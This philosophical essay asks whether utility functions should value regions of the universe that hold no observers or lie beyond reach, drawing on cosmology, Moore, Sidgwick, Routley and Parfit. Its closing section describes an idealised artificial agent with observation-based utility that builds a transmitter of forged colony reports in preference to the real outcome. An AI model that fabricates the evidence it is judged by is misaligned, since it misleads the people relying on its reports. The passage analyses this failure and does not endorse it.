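# Should a utility function count regions of the universe that hold no observers or lie out of reach?

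## What does the question ask, and which regions does it concern?

In decision theory, a utility function gives a number to each complete way the world could go, and the agent prefers worlds with higher numbers. Because the function ranks whole worlds, it can give weight to places the agent will never visit or hear about, such as a galaxy where nobody lives or one that no signal from Earth can reach. Value theorists and decision theorists disagree about whether it should count such places.

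In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and decision theory, described a case that turns the disagreement into a practical choice. People can launch a ship at nearly the speed of light towards a distant supercluster, a vast collection of galaxies. The passengers will found a colony and live happily there, but by the time they arrive, the universe will have expanded so much that no message from them can ever get back. The choice is whether the launch is worth the effort. Yudkowsky raised the case to explain why anyone would bother to think about things they can never observe.

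### Utility, value and observers

Most reasons for caring about a distant place are instrumental, which means that people value the place for its effects on something else, as they might value an asteroid mine for its ore. Something has terminal value for an agent if the agent values it for its own sake. The colony has almost no instrumental value for the people at home, since nothing it makes or learns comes back to them. The launch may have some, since people might enjoy having sent the ship. So if the colony counts for much in their utility function, it has terminal value for them.

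Suppose the world has only two regions, home and the supercluster, and that home is worth 10 points if the ship never leaves and 7 if it does, because the launch uses up things that people at home would have enjoyed. The supercluster is worth 0 without the colony and 6 with it. An agent that adds up both regions gets 10 for staying and 13 for launching, so it launches. An agent that gives the supercluster no weight compares 10 with 7 and keeps the ship at home. These two agents can agree on every fact, including what the colonists' lives would be like, and differ only in what they prefer.

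The agent that launches has an additive utility function, which means the value of its world is the sum of the values of the regions, and no region's value depends on what the others contain. Many utility functions are not additive. Someone might badly want at least one flourishing civilisation to exist and care much less about a second. For that person the colony might be worth 6 points if home were dead but only 1 if home were thriving, in which case launching would total 8 points, against 10 for not launching. Nobody can say what the supercluster is worth to such an agent without knowing what the rest of the universe contains.

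An observer is a being that has experiences. Cameras and thermometers have none, so a planet with a working weather station and no inhabitants holds no observers. It is sometimes unclear what counts as an observer. For example, whether a planet of insects holds any observers depends on whether insects experience anything. The astronomer Ćirković wrote in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* that a similar problem had plagued the whole field that studies what people may infer from the fact that they exist.

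### Empty, unaffectable and one-way regions

Loose talk about "the rest of the universe" runs together three properties. An empty region contains no observers over the whole period considered (a dead planet that settlers reach next century does not qualify). An unaffectable region is one that nothing the agent does from now on can causally influence. A one-way region is one that the agent can still influence but from which no signal will ever return. A region can have any of these properties without the others:

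| Region | Holds no observers | Unaffectable | Affectable, but never observable from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dead planet nearby | Yes | No | No |
| An inhabited galaxy beyond the horizon | No | Yes | No |
| The colony | No | No | Yes |

By definition, no region is both unaffectable and one-way, but either kind can be empty. If nobody already lives in the supercluster, it is an empty one-way region until the ship arrives, and choosing whether to launch means choosing whether it stays empty.

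The distinction between these cases matters because they raise different doubts. One may doubt that anything on the dead planet could be good or bad, since nobody experiences it. The inhabited galaxy does contain experiences, but caring about them seems pointless if no act can change them. Neither doubt applies to the colony, because people live there and our choices can affect them, and we lack only news of them.

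We can also observe some regions that we can't affect. Ancient Rome left evidence all over Europe, but nobody can now change what happened in Roman times. Strictly speaking, a region is a stretch of space over a stretch of time, so we can't affect any region in the past, or most of what a large telescope shows.

### Why some messages never come back

Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) uses light cones to explain the limits on what can affect what. The future light cone of an event, such as the launch, contains every place and time that something leaving the event at light speed or slower could reach, and so everything the event could affect. The past light cone contains every event from which something could have arrived, and so everything that could have affected the launch or that people there could know about. The speed of light by itself only causes delay, so if space did not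 expand, any message from the colony would eventually get home.

But space does expand. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of its Local Group, while the distances between such groups keep growing. Cosmologists describe the growth with a scale factor, a(t), which they set to 1 today. Dividing it out of a distance gives the comoving distance, which works like a distance on a map whose grid stretches along with space: the groups stay roughly where they are on the map. Light, however, slows down on the map, because each light year of it takes longer to cross as space stretches. A signal that leaves today covers in total a comoving distance of

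D = c ∫ dt / a(t), taken from today to the infinite future.

Some galaxies lie permanently out of reach only if the total distance light can cover on the map is finite. Suppose that lengths double every 12 billion years, the rate Ord gives for the far future. Light then covers about 8.7 billion light years of the map during the first doubling and half the previous distance during each later one, so the total never passes 17.3 billion. If the expansion were slowing down instead, as it would in a universe containing only matter, the total would grow without limit and light would eventually reach every galaxy.

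The real expansion has not yet settled into steady doubling, and light sent out today can eventually reach places that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything within that radius the affectable universe. Its edge is the cosmic event horizon, which cosmologists usually define as the distance beyond which signals from events happening now can never reach us. The two definitions give the same distance because outgoing and incoming light have the same expansion to cross. The particle horizon, which bounds the observable universe, is the current distance to the farthest things already in view. For light that has travelled since the Big Bang, that distance is 46.4 billion light years.

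| Limit | Radius today (billion light years) | Galaxies inside (rough) |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest place a traveller could reach and still report back from | 8.2 | 2 billion |
| Affectable universe (event horizon) | 16.5 | 20 billion |
| Observable universe (particle horizon) | 46.4 | 400 billion |
| What will ever come into view from here | 62.9 | over 800 billion |

Fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe are still within reach, and about three more drop out every year, so delay reduces what can be reached. The galaxy counts are uncertain, because surveys may have missed many faint galaxies. The percentage is more reliable, because it follows from the ratio of the reachable volume to the observable volume, (16.5/46.4)³, which is about 4.5 per cent. It holds however many galaxies there are, provided that they are spread evenly.

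Ord complains that many discussions treat the edge of the observable universe as the limit for everything. Ćirković had earlier complained that writers usually mix up observers who are not yet in causal contact with us and those beyond the event horizon, who never will be. A signal sent today can still reach some galaxies that recede faster than light, though people often think this is impossible. Galaxies recede that fast from about 14.4 billion light years outwards, and the affectable universe extends farther than that.

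Other calculations agree closely with Ord's. Davis (2025), in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, puts the particle horizon at about 46 billion light years and, like Ord, finds that galaxies at a redshift of about 1.8 are crossing the event horizon now. (Redshift measures how much expansion has stretched a galaxy's light; at 1.8, the waves arrive 2.8 times as long as when they left.) Friedman, Kaiser and Gallicchio (2013), in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events*, got 1.87 using data from the Planck satellite. All of these calculations assume the same cosmological model, so their agreement checks the arithmetic but not the model.

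The colony lies inside the affectable universe, but its reply can never reach Earth because the outward trip and the reply can together cover at most 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances. Suppose the supercluster is 12 billion light years away. A ship travelling at almost the speed of light gets there in somewhat less than 30 billion years by clocks at home. Light sent back at that point can cover only another 4.5 billion of the 12 billion light years to Earth, however long it travels. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay explained, the colony is in the future light cone of the people who launch the ship, but they are never in the colony's future light cone at any later time.

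Astronomers at home keep receiving old light from the supercluster, but it grows redder and dimmer. The events they see unfold more and more slowly, approaching a certain date but never passing it. The ship lands after that date, so astronomers at home never see it land.

A ship travelling at nearly light speed can get a reply home only from the inner half of the affectable radius, which holds one eighth of the volume. The other seven eighths or so of the places it could ever reach are one-way, because it could arrive there but no reply could get home. The colony is therefore a much less exotic case than it sounds. By the same calculation, a ship that keeps up half the speed of light can get 8.2 billion light years out but can radio home from no farther than 5.5 billion, so about 70 per cent of its reachable volume is one-way.

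### What if the acceleration ends?

These figures come from ΛCDM, the standard model of cosmology. In this model, dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density as space expands. Ord points out that a somewhat different kind of dark energy would change little as long as the expansion kept accelerating. If the acceleration stopped permanently and the universe kept expanding, the limit on how many galaxies a traveller could reach would disappear.

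The constant-density assumption looks less safe than it did when Ord wrote. Data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps distances to millions of galaxies, show signs that dark energy changes over time. *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) puts the preference for changing dark energy at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which other data are combined with DESI's. Physicists normally want 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. However, results from the full data of a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, are broadly consistent with the standard model, according to STFC's *Scientists release most detailed analysis on expanding Universe* (January 2026).

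Dark energy could also change without the acceleration ending. *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reports that Phil Wiseman's team at Southampton rebutted a November 2025 claim that the expansion is already slowing, and found that it is still speeding up. This finding does not settle what will happen in the distant future, for which the models give different predictions. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (2025) describes models in which the acceleration is temporary. In the model of this kind that *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) develops, the universe later expands as if it held only matter, so the integral for D is infinite and there is no event horizon. A message from the colony would then reach home after an enormous delay. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that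 the universe will collapse, in which case time might run out before some messages arrived.

On present evidence, it seems reasonable to use Ord's figures provisionally. How many galaxies are one-way or unaffectable is a question for physics. If the cosmological model changed, the question of whether an agent should care about such places would remain, because an agent can have preferences about a universe with horizons even if it lives in one without them.

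### Other universes and other branches

Some places would be out of reach however space expanded. *Concluding Perspective*, an essay on cosmology and the idea of a multiverse, moves outwards in steps, from galaxies too far away for present telescopes, to galaxies whose light has not reached us yet, to those whose light never will, and finally to galaxies in space-times wholly separate from ours. The essay suggests that there is no step at which things obviously stop being real. That may be right, but it is an argument about what exists, and someone can accept that a separate universe is real and still give it no weight in a utility function.

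If separate universes exist, nothing we do here affects them. Evidence about them is also hard to get. *Causal structures in inflation* (2016) finds that the limits on how far we can see greatly restrict which claims about a multiverse we could test by observation.

Quantum mechanics may add more cases. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world, and the branches soon stop interacting for all practical purposes. An agent cannot affect branches that have already split off from its own. Branches that have yet to split off are more like the colony, because the agent's actions today affect all of them but each of its later selves will observe only one.

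## Can a place that nobody ever experiences have value?

The obvious reason the colony in the launch case might have value is that people live there. Nobody lives on a dead planet, and on one long-standing view nothing about such a place can be good or bad in itself, however near it is. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, gave a classic statement of this view in *The Methods of Ethics*. He found that, apart from qualities of human beings, none of the lasting things people commonly call good seemed good without some relation to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling".

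Sidgwick's main example was beauty. People call landscapes beautiful, and some insist that beauty is objective, but he took them to mean only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds. He thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He acknowledged that someone may devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking of the people who will look at them. Similarly, someone may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who ends up with it, although knowledge exists only in minds. But pursuing beauty without thinking of observers does not show that beauty would have value if there were none.

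Sidgwick required only that someone could contemplate a place. An unvisited valley meets that condition because someone could walk into it, but a region that no observer could ever see does not.

### Moore's two worlds

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore quoted this passage at length in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), and rejected it. Sidgwick had written that no one would think it rational to produce unseen beauty, and Moore answered that he did. His test goes as follows:

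1. Imagine a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion.
2. Imagine the ugliest possible world, a single heap of filth with no redeeming feature.
3. Stipulate that no human being has ever lived in either world or seen it, and that none ever could.
4. Ask whether it is better that the beautiful world should exist than the ugly one, and whether it would be well to do what we could to produce it.

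Moore answered yes to both questions. The third step makes the case relevant to Sidgwick because it removes every effect that the worlds could have on human feelings. But it covers only human beings, and an animal that enjoyed the sunsets would spoil the comparison. To apply to empty regions, the case has to exclude every observer.

Moore later turned the test into a general method for finding what has intrinsic value, or value in itself and not as a means. Intrinsic value differs from terminal value, which is always value for some agent, because Moore thought things had it whatever anyone preferred. He asked which things we would judge good if they existed by themselves, "in absolute isolation" (quoted in Lamb 2018, *The Last Man*). For example, a forest near a city supplies timber and pleasant walks. If we imagine the forest existing alone, those benefits disappear, and any value left belongs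 to the forest itself.

Moore gave unseen beauty very little weight in practice. He granted that any real choice affects conscious beings, and that some of these effects always matter more than mere beauty. In *The Ideal*, the sixth chapter of the same book, he called the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with that of the consciousness of beauty. He and Sidgwick therefore disagree about whether unseen beauty has no value or a very small amount.

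Since most of the universe may well be empty, even a tiny value per galaxy could add up. Suppose the beauty of a dead galaxy is worth a millionth of a point, on the scale where the colony is worth 6. Roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and if they were all dead and beautiful, an additive utility function would give them a total of 20,000 points. Moore could have rejected this calculation, because he held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts.

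He inferred from the isolated worlds that the existence of beauty also adds something to a world with people in it. But if he was right about wholes and parts, this doesn't follow. Someone whose values are not additive might prefer the beautiful world to the ugly one when each is all there is, and still think that one more lifeless galaxy adds nothing to a universe with inhabitants. Our own choices are always about a universe with inhabitants, since any empty region we could affect is in the same universe as us.

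### Does the test smuggle in a viewer?

One objection is that nobody can carry out the third step. A reader who imagines a sunset imagines it from a particular viewpoint, in the colours that human eyes would see. She pictures both worlds as they would look to a visitor, enjoys one and recoils from the other, and may then mistake her reaction for a judgement about worlds without visitors. Moore's description makes this mistake more likely, since he fills the first world with whatever the reader most admires and the second with everything "most disgusting to us".

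Moore's own definition of beauty adds to the difficulty. In *The Ideal* he suggested that a thing is beautiful if the admiring contemplation of it is good in itself. Calling a world beautiful then means that contemplating it would be good, but the third step guarantees that nobody will. Moore could fairly reply that the definition concerns only what contemplation would be like if it happened, just as a berry can be poisonous though nobody ever eats it. But a poisonous berry does no harm if nobody eats it. The definition allows an unseen world to be beautiful but doesn't explain why its beauty should be worth anything.

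The objection does not refute Moore, because people can think about the Earth before there were eyes without imagining an observer there, and they can correctly judge that it was hot. But geologists can check that judgment against rocks, while a reader's only evidence about Moore's two worlds is their own reaction. A rough test would be to describe both worlds only as lists of masses and positions. Most people would probably have no preference between the lists, but that may be because a list fails to convey beauty. The test therefore can't show whether a reader who prefers the beautiful world prefers the world itself or the view of it.

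### Moore's retreat

Nine years later Moore gave a different answer. In *Intrinsic Value*, the last chapter of his *Ethics* (1912), he wrote that a thing seems to be good in itself only if it includes "both some feeling and also some other form of consciousness", and that nothing seems to be intrinsically bad unless it contains some feeling. If so, the beautiful world and the heap of filth both have zero intrinsic value. Moore put this tentatively, in one of two closing remarks, and did not return to the two worlds. He was firmer by 1942. In a reply to critics that Lamb quotes, he accepted, as he had not in *Principia*, that a state of affairs can be good only if somebody is having some experience.

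Lamb also quotes a passage from *Ethics* in which Moore still tells readers to compare things by asking which had better exist quite alone. So Moore used the same method twice and got opposite results, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either one.

Moore thought that a good thing must contain an experience but may contain other things that matter as well. In *Intrinsic Value* he held that something worthless by itself can make a whole better. He thought that adding knowledge and a sense of beauty to a world of pleasure improves it, even if the amount of pleasure stays the same. In *Principia* he had also imagined a person who forever contemplates beautiful scenery that isn't real, and he judged this universe greatly inferior to one in which the scenery exists. Together, these claims could support the view that a dead galaxy is worth nothing alone but improves the universe if somebody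 far away pictures it correctly and admires it, even if nobody ever visits or sees it. A galaxy that nobody ever thought about would still be worth nothing.

### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Richard Sylvan, imagined the last survivor of the collapse of the world system, who sets about killing every animal and plant he can. The killing can be painless. Routley thought that the man acts wrongly, and he used the case against a principle he considered central to Western ethics, that people should be free to do as they wish provided that they do not harm others and are not likely to harm themselves irreparably. As Lamb sets out the argument, if the principle is true, the last man's act is permissible, but the act is not permissible, so the principle is false.

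Many of the animals are presumably observers, so someone who cares only about experiences can object that the man cuts short lives they would have enjoyed. *The Modal Last Man* (2011), a blog post about an event in Routley's memory, gives a version in which the man cuts down all the trees for fun. If no animals are left and he is about to die, the Earth will soon hold no observers whatever he does, and his choice affects only whether it has forests. Lamb suggests that the man could even arrange for the destruction to begin after his death, so that he does not experience it either.

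The last man case improves on Moore's worlds because someone could actually face the choice, and because it does not depend on beauty. A dull swamp would serve as well as a forest. But the last man destroys something, and people may object to destruction for reasons that do not apply to places that were always bare. If felling the forest were wrong because of the forest's value, then a planet that could have had a forest but never got one would be just as great a loss. It is far from clear that everyone who condemns the last man would regret every bare planet in the same way.

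Lamb points out that Routley never mentions intrinsic value in his 1973 paper. Routley concludes there only that the principle fails and that people need a new ethic. He did suggest repairing the principle by counting as harm whatever would harm others if they were placed in the environment, but he called this "none too adequate". According to *The Modal Last Man*, Lamb presented Routley's answer at the event as the claim that a thing can have value without any actual valuer. This suggests that a possible valuer is enough. But possible valuers are too easy to find, since some possible being would adore Moore's heap of filth. If only sensible valuers count, we still need to know what makes the forest a sensible thing to value.

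Early philosophers writing on the last man case disagreed about the intuition itself. In 1974 Stanley Benn extended it to art. He suggested that if all humans were doomed to die, anyone who cared about art would have a further reason for regret if some outstanding works were destroyed at the same moment. Lamb doubts that many people share this reaction. Don Mannison held that a world without valuers has no values, and asked what anyone could say to a person who did not share the intuition about the last man.

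In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), Richard and Val Routley tried to block one way of defending a position like Mannison's. They argued that a definition tying "value" to human beings makes a substantive claim that others may reject, and is not a harmless abbreviation, because people already understand the word and ordinary usage does not restrict it in this way. This seems right, so nobody can win the argument by definition. But their argument still gives Mannison's unmoved listener no reason to care about the trees.

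### Is the fault in the man?

Another reply is that the case reveals a flaw in the man's character rather than any value in the trees. Someone who fells every tree on Earth for fun is callous or spiteful, and we can condemn him for that without thinking that the trees matter in themselves. Similarly, we can think badly of someone who spits on a stranger's photograph without thinking that the photograph was harmed.

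Routley offered a second case that answers this reply. The last people are numerous, and they know that radiation has left them unable to have children. They humanely exterminate the wild animals and the fish, farm all the arable land, and replace the remaining forests with quarries and plantations. They do this for respectable reasons, perhaps to satisfy reasonable needs or to keep everyone too busy to dwell on their coming extinction. Routley still thought they behaved badly. When J. Baird Callicott retold the case in 1979, he made the last people act out of bitterness, which, as Lamb notes, removed the respectable motives that made the case useful.

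In the second case, the last people gain something from what they do, so anyone who condemns them has to think that the forests and wild animals are worth more than those gains. That is harder to accept than the claim that a man should not destroy things for fun. The last people might also have a fault of character other than malice, such as wastefulness or arrogance about their place in nature.

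The argument has continued to draw critics, including Peterson and Sandin (2013) in *The last man argument revisited*. Altshuler also looks for an explanation in facts about humans. He examines environmental virtue ethics, which judges how people treat nature by the character they show, and views like that of the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. On these accounts, the limits on what we may do to nature depend on what human beings are like, and nonhuman things need no feature of their own that obliges us. The case is also hard to design well. If the last man is too much like us, ordinary human concerns may explain why we judge his act wrong, but if we remove everything human from the story, it becomes unclear what calling his act wrong would mean.

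One way to remove the last man's character from the case is to suppose that he dies peacefully and leaves the forests standing, and that an asteroid then either hits the Earth or misses it. Anyone who hopes for the forests' sake that it misses is not judging anybody's character. But this is Moore's comparison again, in which a reader pictures two unseen worlds. The last man case therefore adds little independent support for value in empty regions, because a fault in the man can explain much of its extra force, and the rest is open to the same doubts as Moore's test.

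### What the views imply for particular places

Many of these disagreements depend on the experience requirement, the claim about welfare that nothing can make someone's life go better or worse unless it affects what she experiences. Sidgwick made a broader claim about value in general, that nothing is good unless it is related to some consciousness. One can accept Sidgwick's claim and reject the experience requirement, for instance by holding that all value depends on beings with experiences but that things they never notice can still benefit them.

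The table shows the implications of four views about what matters in itself. The planet in the third column is assumed never to have any observers.

| What matters in itself | A galaxy that stays dead | A planet with plants but no observers | A dead galaxy that people could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only experiences | No value | No value | None yet, perhaps a great deal later |
| Only welfare, including satisfied desires | None, unless someone has a desire about it | None, unless someone has a desire about it | As for a dead galaxy, plus the welfare of any settlers |
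| Life or ecosystems | No value | Some value | None yet, some if life arrives |
| Beauty | Some, if it is beautiful | Some, if it is beautiful | Some already, which settlers might increase or destroy |

The second row needs the most explanation. On some theories of welfare, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants, whether or not she ever finds out. Robert Elliot gave an example in 1978, which Lamb reports: if Routley desires in 1978 that stands of mountain ash should remain in 2078, that desire is a reason to assign value to their remaining. Routley need not feel any satisfaction or even be alive by then. In this way an observer in one place and time can give value to a place that has no observers. (Whether the value then lies in the trees or only comes from the person who wants them is a separate matter.)

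This view does not reliably protect the forest. The last man wants it destroyed, and his desire also counts. It is satisfied even if the destruction begins after his death. If enough people in the past wanted the forest to survive, their desires may outweigh his, but if nobody ever did, the view implies that felling it is better. Routley similarly thought that the survival of blue whales should not depend on what people see on television.

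Only the last two rows break with Sidgwick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, the field began in the early 1970s partly by asking whether there are rational arguments for giving the natural environment intrinsic value. Some theorists see no need to do so and defend an enlightened anthropocentrism. They have a strong case on Earth, where human well-being depends on a sustainable environment, but that dependence gives no reason to care about plants on a planet that nobody will visit. In such places, it matters whether life has value for its own sake. People who value life and people who value beauty are often allies on Earth, but they may disagree about a dead galaxy, which has no life to protect and may have a good deal of beauty.

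### Empty now and empty for ever

The galaxy in the last column of the table may not stay empty. Someone who places no value on dead matter may still greatly value what it could become.

Suppose people can strip a dead galaxy now of fuel that would be worth 3 points at home. If they leave it alone, there is a 1 per cent chance that settlers will one day have lives there worth 1,000 points. The expected value of leaving it is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points, so an agent that cares only about experiences leaves it alone. If settlement were impossible, the same agent would strip the galaxy for even the smallest gain. The galaxy's potential value is therefore purely instrumental. It can also be negative. If the settlers' lives would be worth −1,000 points, leaving the galaxy open to them would have an expected value of −10 points, and the agent would give up as much as 10 points to prevent settlement.

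Potential value depends on a real chance that observers will exist. Routley's answer instead relies on merely possible valuers, who are supposed to give value to a forest that will certainly remain unseen.

About three galaxies pass out of our reach every year, by Ord's figures, and agents that care about potential will also react differently to this than agents that care about beauty. An agent that cares only about experiences loses whatever good our descendants might have brought about in each galaxy. An agent that values the beauty of dead galaxies loses only the chance to improve or protect one, since the galaxy is still as beautiful as it was.

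While a galaxy remains within reach, these agents may disagree about whether to settle it. Someone who values untouched beauty highly enough may want to keep settlers out, as proposals for wilderness in space would. Moore's 1903 view gives this little support, because he thought that the pursuit of beauty for its own sake must give way whenever a greater good is equally attainable. But some regions might stay empty whatever anyone did, perhaps because they were too hostile to live in. If our efforts there could produce nothing better than beauty and took nothing away from conscious beings, the same view would give us a positive duty to make those regions more beautiful. On his 1912 view, doing so would add no value.

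## Can an agent have preferences about what it will never observe?

The colony in the launch case has conscious inhabitants, so Sidgwick's doubt about places without consciousness does not apply to it. But the people who launch the ship will never learn how the colony fares, and some conclude that its fate can't sensibly matter to them, however many people live there.

### The verificationist objection

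Verificationism is the view that a claim has meaning only if some observation could count for or against it. To apply it to preferences, imagine two futures for a colony ship leaving Earth. In one, the ship lands and its colony thrives for a billion years. In the other, the ship vanishes just after sending out the last light that can ever reach Earth. Telescopes on Earth record the same light in both futures, and everyone there has the same experiences, memories and feelings. The verificationist concludes that no preference between the two futures can matter to anyone on Earth.

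Several commenters on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* raised versions of this objection. One wrote that someone who believed the universe stopped at the edges of his light cones would expect the same experiences as Yudkowsky, so there was no point in arguing about it. Another treated existence as a relation between things. On this view, a photon stops existing relative to Yudkowsky once it can no longer affect anything that interacts with him, and whether it exists relative to other things is undefined. This version is harder to dismiss than it looks, because someone who holds it only has to deny that there is any further fact about whether the photon exists, not claim that anything dramatic happens to it.

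A third commenter proposed ignoring any model of reality in which all actions are equally good, arguing that such a model is useless even if true. That may be a sensible rule, but it doesn't justify ignoring the colony. If launching the ship would produce happy colonists, launching and staying are equally good in this respect only to someone who already gives the colonists no weight.

The objection claims that there is no truth about what becomes of the colony, and that even if there were one, it could not matter to anyone at home. A person can reject the first claim and still accept the second.

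### Implied and additional invisibles

Yudkowsky's essay mainly answers the claim about facts. He imagines sending a photon into one of the great voids between superclusters, where it will eventually pass beyond any possible contact with us. He thinks we should believe it still exists after that, because the laws of physics imply that it does and we have tested those laws extensively on things we can observe.

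Yudkowsky argues that Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer simpler theories, does not count against unseen matter, because a theory's simplicity depends on its laws and not on how many objects it implies. In Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the razor, the complexity of a theory is the length of the shortest computer program that simulates it, however much memory the program needs when it runs. If the program takes 100 bits, about 2¹⁰⁰ other programs have the same length, so the theory starts with a probability of roughly 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Another billion galaxies that obey the same equations do not make the program longer, but a rule that things vanish once they are out of reach does. If the rule takes 20 more bits, the theory becomes about a million times less probable, and no observation from here could make up the difference, since both theories predict that we will see the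 same things.

Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes two kinds of belief about unseen things. Belief in the implied invisible follows from general laws that we have tested elsewhere. Belief in the additional invisible adds an unseen event or law that nothing we have tested implies, as when someone believes for no reason that the photon hit a speck of dust on its way out. He suggests leaving the probability of an additional invisible where it was before we thought about it. With this distinction, someone can care about an unobservable colony without having to take ghosts seriously. The ship's continued journey is an implied invisible. We can infer, with less certainty, that the colonists will probably be happy from what we know about people, the ship and its destination. Their election of a poet as first president would be an additional invisible, so we shouldn't base plans on it.

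Some commenters thought this penalized the unseen universe too little. One objected that a simulation needs the starting positions of all the particles, which are as much a part of the program as the laws are. Yudkowsky partly allows for this in his essay, where he says that extra particles do count if the theory's predictions depend on exactly where they started. But the objection has little force against the ship, because the people who launch it already know where it started. Another commenter suggested a small penalty for memory, growing only with the logarithm of the amount used, and expected it would rarely change a judgement.

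Yudkowsky also argued that a vanishing photon would violate the conservation of energy. A commenter fairly replied that we accept this law because of empirical evidence and would have to give it up if energy could disappear. This reply doesn't defeat the argument from simplicity, because a conservation law with an exception for distant photons is longer than one without.

In a later essay, *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky considered the claim that on a certain day in 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. Nobody will ever be able to test this claim, yet it seems false rather than meaningless. He suggested that a statement can be true or false of our universe if it concerns things we can find by tracing causal links forwards or backwards from ourselves. We can find the ship by tracing back from what we saw to the shipyard, then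 forwards to the ship. A wholly separate universe has no such links to us, so on this rule it is unclear how anyone could refer to it. A person who cares about such universes would then need another account of what she cares about.

### From belief to concern

Yudkowsky closes by asking whether to launch the ship or to think that it blips out of existence. The question leaves out someone who believes that the ship arrives and doesn't care. Occam's razor only helps us judge what exists, so it doesn't show that this person has made a mistake. Showing that they should care about the ship would take a separate argument.

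One commenter imagined putting a person in a black box that tortures him for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence, so that nobody could ever observe what happened. The commenter pointed out that he can't observe the torture any more than he can observe the departing photon, but that he still assigns the torture a distinct negative value.

A verificationist could reply that the commenter would know what he had done and feel guilty, which is an ordinary difference in his experience. To remove that difference, suppose someone is offered a small sum of money to fill the box, and that whether or not he accepts, he immediately takes a pill that makes him forget the offer and his choice. His later life is then the same either way, except that he is slightly richer if he fills the box. If only his own future experiences can matter to him, he should take the money. Hardly anyone would find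 this acceptable, and most people would also want the box to be empty if a stranger were making the choice.

The verificationist might also distinguish the box from the colony on the grounds that somebody could open the box, whereas physics forbids any news from the colony. But torture inside a box that could never be opened would still matter. The case does not support concern for a dead galaxy, because the victim in the box is an observer. It shows only that people can care about what they themselves will never observe, not that they can care about what nobody observes.

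In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who describes her ambitions and her hopes and fears about achieving them. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again. This desire is not odd. He wants her to succeed, rather than to hear that she has or to feel pleased about it later, although he might enjoy both.

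People have similar desires about what happens after they die. If the dead experience nothing, everything after a person's death is as unobservable to her as the colony is to the people at home. Yet people write wills and buy life insurance, and few parents would accept a yearly payment for life if it meant that their children would be tortured after the parents died. Most parents would still want a real insurance policy even if a hypnotist could, for less money, make them believe they had one, so they aren't paying only for the comfort of believing that their children will be safe.

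Another comment on Yudkowsky's essay challenges the line between observable and unobservable effects. A person who decides to eat does not interact with the later self who enjoys the meal. She brings that self about, much as the people who launch the ship bring the colonists about. If a preference could only concern what the agent observes at the moment of choosing, it could hardly concern the future at all, so a verificationist must count observations by the agent's later selves. He then has to explain why the colonists' observations don't count. He can say that the later selves are her and the colonists are not, but that is an appeal to self-interest rather than verification.

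The people in these cases have preferences about things they will never observe, so such preferences are possible, but this doesn't establish whether anyone ought to have them.

### Does an unseen success benefit anyone at home?

Much of the objection's appeal comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "matter to the agent". It can mean that the agent has a preference about something, or that the thing makes the agent's own life go better or worse. In another of Parfit's examples, he meets a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal and strongly wants him to recover. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. Parfit's desire has been fulfilled, but he found it implausible that the cure made his own life go better. He used the case to reject the theory that a person benefits whenever one of their desires is fulfilled.

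Some unseen events may still affect how well a life goes. Parfit discussed a narrower view, called the Success Theory, that counts only a person's desires about her own life. Suppose a man tries hard to be a good parent and then goes into exile, where he can never get news of his children. Their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made in raising them. On the Success Theory, his life has gone worse than he thinks, because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not. An engineer who spent forty years designing the colony ship might likewise have a better life if the colony thrives, but a bystander who wished the ship well would not. Anyone who accepts the experience requirement will deny that the colony's success benefits either of them.

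The launch decision does not depend on which theory of welfare is right. The 6 points that the launching agent gives to the colony need not represent any benefit to anyone at home. The word "utility" can mislead because it once meant pleasure or welfare. Even if the verificationist is right that the colony's fate makes no difference to how well anyone at home lives, that wouldn't show that people there can't prefer one fate to the other.

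### Utility functions over observations and over worlds

Researchers who study idealised artificial agents have made the same distinction mathematically. In their usual framework, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, receives an observation, acts again and so on, which produces a history

h = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ, oₜ),

where each a is an action and each o an observation. An observation-based utility function assigns numbers using only the o's. A world-based function assigns them to states of the world, including states that the agent has to infer.

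These functions can recommend very different acts in the launch case. Any report that reaches home and claims to be from the colony must be a forgery. Suppose the people at home could build a nearby transmitter that broadcasts cheerful reports in the colonists' names, and building it would subtract 1 point. The observation-based agent adds 6 points if it receives reports of a thriving colony, and the world-based agent adds 6 points if the colony thrives.

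| Option | Value at home | Observation-based total | World-based total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Launch the ship | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Build the transmitter | 9 | 15 | 9 |

The observation-based agent builds the transmitter. It may know that the reports are false, but that doesn't lower its utility. The world-based agent launches the ship and places no value on the reports. It doesn't need to be certain that the colony will succeed. If the chance of success is 80 per cent, launching is worth 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 11.8 points, which is still better than doing nothing.

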